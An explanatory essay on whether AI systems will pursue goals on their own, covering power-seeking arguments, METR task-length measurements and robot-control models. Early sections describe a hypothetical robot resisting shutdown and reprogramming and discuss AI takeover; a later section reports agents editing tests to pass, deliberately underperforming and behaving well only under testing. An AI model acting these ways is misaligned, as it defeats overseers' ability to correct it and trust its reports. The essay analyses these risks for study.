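Suppose Omohundro's chess robot always chooses the option with the most expected wins over the next thirty days. It wins six games a day. If its owner switches it off for good tonight, it will win no more games. If it tries to block the switch and has a probability *p* of succeeding, it can expect 180*p* wins. For any *p* above zero, that is better than no wins, so the robot resists, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Reprogramming it to play draughts would also reduce its future chess wins to zero, so it would try to prevent that for the same reason. A second computer that let it win seven games a day would add thirty wins.

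Whether the robot has reason to resist being switched off depends on the circumstances. Suppose the owner wants to switch it off for only one day of repairs, but will scrap it if it resists and fails. Cooperating gives 29 × 6 = 174 expected wins, while resisting still gives 180*p*, so resisting is better only if its chance of success, *p*, is above about 97%. If the robot's only goal is to win its current game, it has no reason to stay on after the game ends.

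The most disputed premise is therefore that nothing outweighs the benefit of gaining power. Carlsmith divides the requirements for power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives. The AI must make plans that govern its behaviour, stick to them and know enough about the world to see how it could gain power. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a program may not have time to break into other computers, even if using them would help. Finally, the AI must prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best legitimate plan, after weighing the chance and consequences of failure and any reluctance about the methods.

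Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation, but finds the case that they would have the incentives much less clear. The exception is an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a method that suited its other values, so even a small benefit from power might be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith doubts that there is a strong commercial reason to build AIs with unlimited time horizons, though helping a company grow for five years may require a fairly long one.

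Bostrom also qualifies his argument. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an AI without advanced technology, and the reasoning is more complicated when an AI has powerful rivals. An AI might also change its own final goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. But an AI with a modest goal won't necessarily behave modestly. An AI built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, stopping only if something else had a higher expected value.

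Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For the chess robot, promoting its goal can mean raising the expected number of wins. The effect of extra resources is much less obvious when an AI's goal is to keep a promise or to act as its user would approve.

Instrumental convergence explains how an AI could acquire sub-goals nobody wanted, but not where its final goal comes from. A chess robot that blocks its off switch is still trying to win at chess, as its owner asked. The convergence argument would look weaker if capable agents with long-term goals regularly passed up easy, promising chances to gain resources or avoid shutdown, including when they had no sign of being watched.

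### Predictors that play characters

According to the simulator view, it is a mistake to ask what a language model wants. The model's outputs during next-token training don't affect which text it sees next, so the training doesn't favour making the world more predictable or keeping the model switched on. Because the text comes from people with many different aims, the model learns to continue the words of a pacifist as readily as those of a general. It can produce what these characters say without having their aims, much as the laws of physics govern how people move but have no goals.

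Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* applies the idea to chatbots, describing ChatGPT as a text predictor playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this account, training on human ratings changes which character it usually plays. Any aims the character has can disappear when the text changes.

This is a good reason to doubt that a model has an aim just because it writes as if it does. It is less reassuring about the model's actions, because if a character writes a valid command to transfer money, the harness will transfer it. Branwen thought goal-directed planning inside a tool was mostly a theoretical worry until seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents.

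The view also fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. When developers later reward an agent for whole runs, its outputs do affect what it sees next, and the reward depends on the results. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* finds a weaker version of this feedback even in models trained only to predict. For example, a model might explain a formula well, and people might repeat its explanation in papers and blogs. Those texts then enter the next model's training data and strengthen the computation that produced the explanation. Over several generations, training could favour computations that change what people write.

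The simulator view now depends on the claim that later training selects a character without giving the model lasting aims. If the same unrequested aim appeared under many unrelated prompts, and in characters with opposite personalities, that would be strong evidence against this claim.

### Intelligence without a desire for power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People seek status and power partly because they descend from social animals that competed for both. Machines have no such ancestry, and their designers can choose their objectives.

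Bostrom accepts much of this. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not care about survival or status for its own sake. But the chess robot in the example had no desire for power either, and it still resisted being switched off because that would stop it from playing chess.

LeCun's argument counters the fear that machines will develop human ambitions, but it answers instrumental convergence only if designers can reliably give an AI the objectives and limits they intend. An AI that kept seeking resources beyond its task despite competent efforts to train it not to would be evidence against this.

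### Building useful AI without agency

Drexler argues that society can have the benefits of very intelligent AI without building agents that pursue broad, long-term goals. A translation system's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, however much it knows about the world. Seeking power would only waste its resources, and training can penalise such waste. Developing the system, checking its quality and upgrading it are also limited tasks, which separate systems can carry out. If high intelligence can serve any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, it can serve one that ends in five minutes. Drexler uses this point to argue against the more sweeping versions of instrumental convergence.

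This doesn't eliminate the pursuit of resources or self-protection. Drexler points out that the economy as a whole already does both, through security services, research and trade, without any single agent planning it. Unconstrained profit-seeking by autonomous companies could still create enormous risks.

Drexler's case depends on whether collections of limited services can nearly match long-running agents in speed and quality. Developers now build general-purpose models that can both translate a sentence and run a long project, whereas in 2019 it was natural to picture a separate system for each service. A service's limits therefore often come from its harness and instructions rather than from the model's abilities. A user who wants more money may also prefer one agent with broad discretion to a set of services that need coordinating. If companies kept replacing limited services with long-running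 agents because the services couldn't compete, Drexler's position would be hard to defend.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and several co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system with two parts. One would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly, and neither would have goals of its own. Researchers could use the system to advance science or to estimate whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

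Branwen's argument is less of a problem for Scientist AI as a safety check on agents than as a replacement for them, because a check wouldn't have to outperform the agents. It would have to predict harm accurately and quickly enough to be worth using. More fundamentally, the proposal assumes that developers can train a very capable predictor without also producing hidden goals. Answers that systematically steered users towards some outcome, at the expense of accuracy, would be evidence against that assumption.

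### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely. But they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people can prevent capable systems from acquiring too much of it.

They expect organisations to extend an AI's authority only after it has worked well where mistakes matter less. For example, a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

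Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Branwen that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails. The person either approves actions without scrutiny or makes the product uncompetitive. They favour methods that don't slow each step, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Their main example of safety paying off commercially is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise. They acknowledge that this didn't happen with social media, partly because harm is harder to trace to a product.

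All this assumes that an AI's behaviour in low-stakes settings is a good guide to its behaviour with more power, which may not hold if it behaves well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. A system that passed careful tests and then behaved very differently once it had more authority would be direct evidence against this view. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting AI lead in either would weaken their case that people using AI can stay in control.

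In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes their optimism. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that external controls are enough without alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend).

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, but Branwen sees some of the strongest pressure for autonomy there. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, which makes it tempting to leave fewer decisions to each pilot.

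## Tests of AI agents on long computer tasks

The arguments about self-direction mostly concern agents that can carry out a plan over days or months. Researchers can measure how close existing agents come to that, at least on computer tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR chose to measure task length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

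### How METR measures a time horizon

METR posts its results on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
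3. It connects a model to a harness and runs it on every task, usually six or eight times.
4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and change the scores where necessary.
5. Software fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length. The fitting software sets *h* and *β* to match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

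Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. The 80% horizon is then about 1 hour 11 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 18 minutes, and on the same curve the 99% horizon is 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks. But the example shows why a long 50% horizon doesn't mean an owner can safely leave an agent alone for the day.

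The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

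### From seconds to hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours |

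These are METR's estimates. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports the estimates for GPT-3.5 through Opus 4.6, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports the one for Mythos Preview.

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time that METR puts at 131 days, which means about sevenfold growth a year. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time is 89 days, which means about 17-fold growth a year.

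The choice of tasks affects these rates. METR's earlier set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while its larger set of 228 gave 131 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

A tenfold increase also may not represent the same progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easier range, but the jump from o1 to Opus 4.6 did not, so the easier range can't explain why growth has stayed fast.

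### Why the latest figures are so uncertain

METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to measure the model's limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview mainly shows that the model had reached the upper limit of what the tasks can measure.

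Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to write and to time. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people an estimated eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR measured human times for only five of those 31.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few research problems about optimising programs, a kind of work that Opus 4.6 does especially well.

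The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

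Measurements of how long tasks take people are also imprecise. METR found that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include some whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

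At least one correction raises the time horizons instead of lowering them. METR's averages ignore people who tried a task and failed, so a task that most people fail can look fairly short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which outsiders don't have the data to check.

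Most of these errors would change the latest horizons by a factor of about two. The horizon grew about 180-fold from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours), so the large increase on this kind of task is well established, even though nobody can say whether a particular model's horizon is 8 hours or 16.

### Work that is harder to check

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR had already listed: a program scores every task, no task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because completing a long programming task is useful in itself. But METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that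 their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check, which supports part of the criticism.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

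One explanation is that a program can check and reward millions of attempts at a coding problem during training, but it can't do this for the choice of a research direction, because the value of that choice may not be clear for a year.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That result predates the leading models of late 2026, so it doesn't show how well they would do.

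In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest ones, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

### What happens inside an AI company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

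Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

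Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a rough comparison. If the typical task lasted 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the two success rates for each month are just enough to determine *h* and *β*:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These numbers come from curves fitted to only two points, and small changes in the rates would change them considerably. Still, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

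The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses more detailed data and reaches a similar figure, an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. Based on these figures, Naam finds that the horizons others have extrapolated for current models from benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times too long. Some forecasts of AI progress rely on such extrapolations.

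Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's contractors are new to each task, and someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task it rates at two hours could be as long as 20 hours on METR's scale. That could account for most of the difference at a 50% success rate. It wouldn't explain a gap of more than thirtyfold at 80%, where the messiness and ambiguity of tasks seem to matter more.

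The company's descriptions of its agents can also give the wrong impression of their reliability. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October rates are consistent with this only if "could" means that the system sometimes completes such tasks.

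In July METR instead compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version.

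GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no verified gains. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best model was better value than people on budgets up to $3,300, while the worst was not better value at any budget. Stronger models have come out since, but the results match a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents do well on a small budget and fall behind people as the budget grows.

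### How errors add up

Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. At 99% per step, it completes the task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the task 90% of the time. This tenfold reduction in the error rate would also let it complete a 1,000-step task 37% of the time.

An agent can also improve its chances by catching its mistakes. If it notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do damage, the error rate per step falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*):

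| Success per step | No repairs | Repairs half its errors | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An agent that makes one error in a hundred steps and repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. But if the first agent also spoils one in a thousand correct steps by trying to fix them, its success rate on a 100-step task drops from 90% to about 82%.

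To fix a mistake, an agent needs a sign that something has gone wrong and a way to undo it. It often has both when programming, since broken code tends to produce an error message and the agent can restore the previous version. But a weak argument in a report produces no error message, and an agent cannot take back a payment once the money is gone.

At OpenAI, AI agents often need close supervision, partly because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial time to correct.

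Real failures don't follow this arithmetic exactly. If every step carried the same independent risk, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is nearer a tenth. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Occasional slips can't account for the tasks it failed every time, which required something the model lacked.

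Most employers can manage this problem by learning which jobs the agent fails at and giving those to people. An AI population with no people to turn to would have to overcome every such failure in the work that kept it running, however good its average performance was.

### Agents that cheat

An agent may also report success after breaking the rules of the task. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests or write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. METR has to look for such runs before it publishes a time horizon, because they would otherwise count as successes. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it also changed or removed some that were easy to cheat on.

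An agent can also miss what its user wants without breaking any explicit rule. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but bad at working out what the user meant, and warns users to watch for cheating.

Cheating belongs to the first of the three grades of self-direction because someone else sets the goal, and the agent only chooses a means that person would have forbidden. An agent can edit a test to get a better score on its assigned task without having any further goal.

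Behaviour that lowered an agent's score to serve some other purpose, such as deliberately doing badly to appear less capable, would be better evidence that the agent has its own aims. METR reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning in 2025 for signs of both deliberate underperformance and cheating. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that the review found many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. That finding covers one model, now more than a year old, and Zvi lists deliberate underperformance among the things to worry about with GPT-6.2 Astra.

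## Tests of models trained to control robots

A software agent can repair a web shop just by writing commands, but to do physical work itself, an AI also needs a robot and a way to turn instructions into movements. Since 2022, researchers have used models for more and more of that conversion. People chose the tasks in all the tests so far, so the results are evidence about physical skill, not self-direction.

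### Choosing among fixed skills

Language models first helped robots by deciding what to do next. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a Google system for a wheeled robot with one arm. If someone spills a drink, a language model might sensibly suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless advice for a robot that can't operate one. SayCan therefore lets the model choose only from a list of skills the robot already has, such as "find a sponge". It picks the skill with the highest value of

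P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill succeeds, given what the robot sees)

The language model supplies the first probability. The second comes from a separate network that learned from successful and failed attempts.

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 50% and "find a sponge" 30%. No sponge is in view, so picking one up has a 5% chance of success and looking for one has a 90% chance. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each step, getting 2.5% and 27%, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds that step to the text and chooses again, repeating this until the best option is "done".

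The robot had 551 skills, and the team tested the system on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. Taking the chance of success into account nearly doubled performance. A better language model also improved the results, without any change to the robot's skills.

But the language model didn't produce any movement. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that putting the steps for making tea in order is the easy part, and that picking up the teapot and filling it is much harder.

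### Movements as words

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a vision-and-language model to output the movements itself, which made it the first VLA. Each command to the robot is a string of eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation and one sets the gripper. The software divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins, so if the hand could move up to 10 cm either way, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide. The model predicts these numbers as tokens, just as it predicts words.

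The robot recordings came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. The team mixed them with images and questions from the web so that the model would learn to control a robot without losing its general knowledge. Tests over about 6,000 trials showed that RT-2 could follow commands that never appeared in the robot recordings, such as putting an object on a particular number. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it chose a rock.

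Knowledge from the web helped RT-2 decide which object to pick up, but its physical skills did not go beyond those in the robot recordings.

The model was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote computers and produced one to three commands a second. A 5-billion-parameter version produced about five. Producing 50 commands a second, at eight tokens per command, would require 400 tokens a second. At the same command rate, a humanoid with 44 joints and one token per joint would require 2,200 tokens a second.

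### Movements in chunks

The start-up Physical Intelligence avoided this bottleneck in π0, a model it introduced in 2024. A vision-and-language model with about 3 billion parameters interprets the images and the instruction, and a much smaller component produces the movements by flow matching. Many image generators use the same method, but here *x*₀ is a chunk of movements instead of a picture. For a robot with two arms and 14 numbers per movement, a chunk of 50 movements is a grid of 700 numbers. The component refines the whole grid at once and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk that covers one second.

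Flow matching also helps when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations reach around the left side of a vase and half around the right, a model that learns the average movement will hit the vase. A flow-matching model can produce either route, depending on the noise it starts with.

The drawback of chunks is that the robot acts on an image that is already out of date. If someone moves the cup halfway through a one-second chunk, the robot keeps reaching for the old position until the next chunk begins. Developers can reduce the delay by running only part of each chunk before computing another. Another approach is to divide the work, as Figure's *Helix* does, between a slow model that interprets the scene and a fast policy that issues 200 commands a second.

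Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, writes a short subtask in words before it produces the movements. Its training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in real homes, along with data from other robots and from the web, and it could do chores in homes that were not in its training data. Kadam and Parsa report that when the developers left out parts of this mixture, data from other robots and places proved important for success in new homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

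### Predicting what will happen

A world action model predicts future images as well as movements, and the chain rule splits that joint prediction into two factors:

P(future images, movements | now) = P(future images | now) × P(movements | future images, now)

Here "now" means the current images and the instruction. A model can learn the first factor from ordinary video, which is plentiful. Only the second factor, which movements would produce the predicted images, requires recordings of movements. Not every world action model calculates the two factors separately, but the equation shows why video generators appeal to roboticists.

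Kadam and Parsa describe several models that combine prediction and movement. GR-2 learned to generate video by training on 38 million clips before it learned any robot actions. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 uses a small world model to generate images of the next subgoal, and the policy then produces movements aimed at reaching that subgoal. Predicting video can waste computation on details that don't affect the task, such as the pattern on a curtain. To avoid this, VLA-JEPA predicts a compressed description of future frames instead of their pixels.

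### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published one of the largest tests of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains the design. Figure took robots running its Helix 2.5 model to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. They had three chores:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, within a minute per toy.
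- To fold towels, it had to bring the four corners of each to within about an inch of one another, within three minutes per towel.
- To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both duvet corners into the top third of the bed and leave the duvet smooth.

Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. For each chore, it used one fixed version of the model in all the homes.

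iFeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that, by Figure's count, robots running Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A second model with the same design and chore training succeeded in 9%. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Evaluators judged both models blind.

The 56% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more if some homes were much harder than others. That margin is far too small to explain the gap between 56% and 9%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot useful skills, although no outside group has repeated it.

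The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that Figure had trained the model on all three chores in other places. Index could also contain people doing the same chores, though iFeng reports that no single test task made up more than 1.9% of it. A robot that could fold towels in any house might still be unable to do a chore it wasn't trained on, such as ironing a shirt.

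The robot's success rate on individual movements is fairly high, though the strict scoring hides this. If it tidied all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and each toy had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 96%. If success on each chore were also independent, the robot would complete all three in one visit only about 18% of the time. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

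Helix 2.5 also gives some reason to doubt that robots will inherit their abilities from text generators. Its predecessor started from a vision-and-language model, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random parameters on Index alone. Like language models, it was trained broadly on human behaviour and then more narrowly on tasks, but its knowledge comes from different data.

### Practised tasks and quick learning

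The start-up Generalist also trains its robot models from scratch. People wearing inexpensive recording devices do everyday activities, and the base model learns from these recordings without any robot data. For GEN-1, introduced in April 2026, Generalist used more than half a million hours of them. It then added about an hour of robot data for each task. The company's figures for three tasks are:

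| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for both GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. These results show that a general model can become reliable at a particular job with little robot data, but not that it can reach 99% reliability on any task an owner might choose. Generalist acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried fell short.

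A run of successes also leaves some doubt about the failure rate. After *n* successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, so the limit for that task is about 3.5%. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, so the limit for that task is below 0.2%. Both limits apply only under the conditions of the test.

In August 2026, Generalist tested how quickly its robot-control model could learn a new task. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts, averaged over ten short tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Success rose to 83% after ten small parameter updates using five minutes of demonstrations per task.

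GEN-1.5 sometimes used methods that weren't in the demonstrations. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana in the same way. When given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Generalist found nothing closely similar in the training data. These are selected examples with no reported success rate, but they go beyond what RT-2 could do. RT-2 could apply its skills to new objects but could not learn new skills from the web.

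### The Humanoid Olympics

Developers usually choose which tasks to report results on, and they may choose the ones their robots do best. In September 2025 Holson proposed 15 challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that anyone could try, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. They included opening doors, turning a sock inside out and cleaning a greasy pan. The robot must be autonomous, the video must be uncut, and the robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson took to do the task.

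Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Just over three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported success on most of the list. The company trained a model based on π0.6 further on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. The robots completed the tasks in 52% of attempts and averaged 72% progress. A standard vision-and-language model given the same training, but without the broad robot training first, never completed a task and averaged 9% progress.

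Understanding AI (2026) counts 10 completed tasks, while Scientific American counts 11. The difference is probably the orange, which the robot peeled with a tool that the rules didn't allow. Another gold task was impossible, regardless of training, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Learning to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Holson warns that a different sock, table or light might make the robot fail.

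In January 2026 Holson published a harder set of challenges, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. Robots had succeeded quickly on his first set, but more than seven months after the second was published, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of its challenges. It is possible that nobody had tried very hard.

### Independent tests

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of the evidence for Epoch AI, found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people and that most demonstrations use robots trained for one task in one setting. The exceptions were folding laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence had shown its robots doing in new homes. But in the company's demonstration of unlocking a door, the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that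 particular lock.

Simulation lets researchers give several models exactly the same tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks. All the models had trained on the same set of recordings of real robots. The success rates were 28% for π0.5, 7% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and 5% for π0. On the most complex tasks, π0.5's rate fell to 13.5%. Newer company models might do better, but these scores show how poorly a robot policy can perform on a test its developers didn't choose.

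Tests on real robots are often too small to measure success rates well. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task and vary only a few conditions. Even with 15 trials, 13 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to 96%. Policies are also usually more sensitive to camera position and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background, so a test that varies only the background would make a policy look more robust than it is.

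### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have no equivalent of the text and pictures that billions of people have put on the web for training data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this shortage a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The number is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. For example, reading 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would take about 90,000 years at 230 words a minute without a break.

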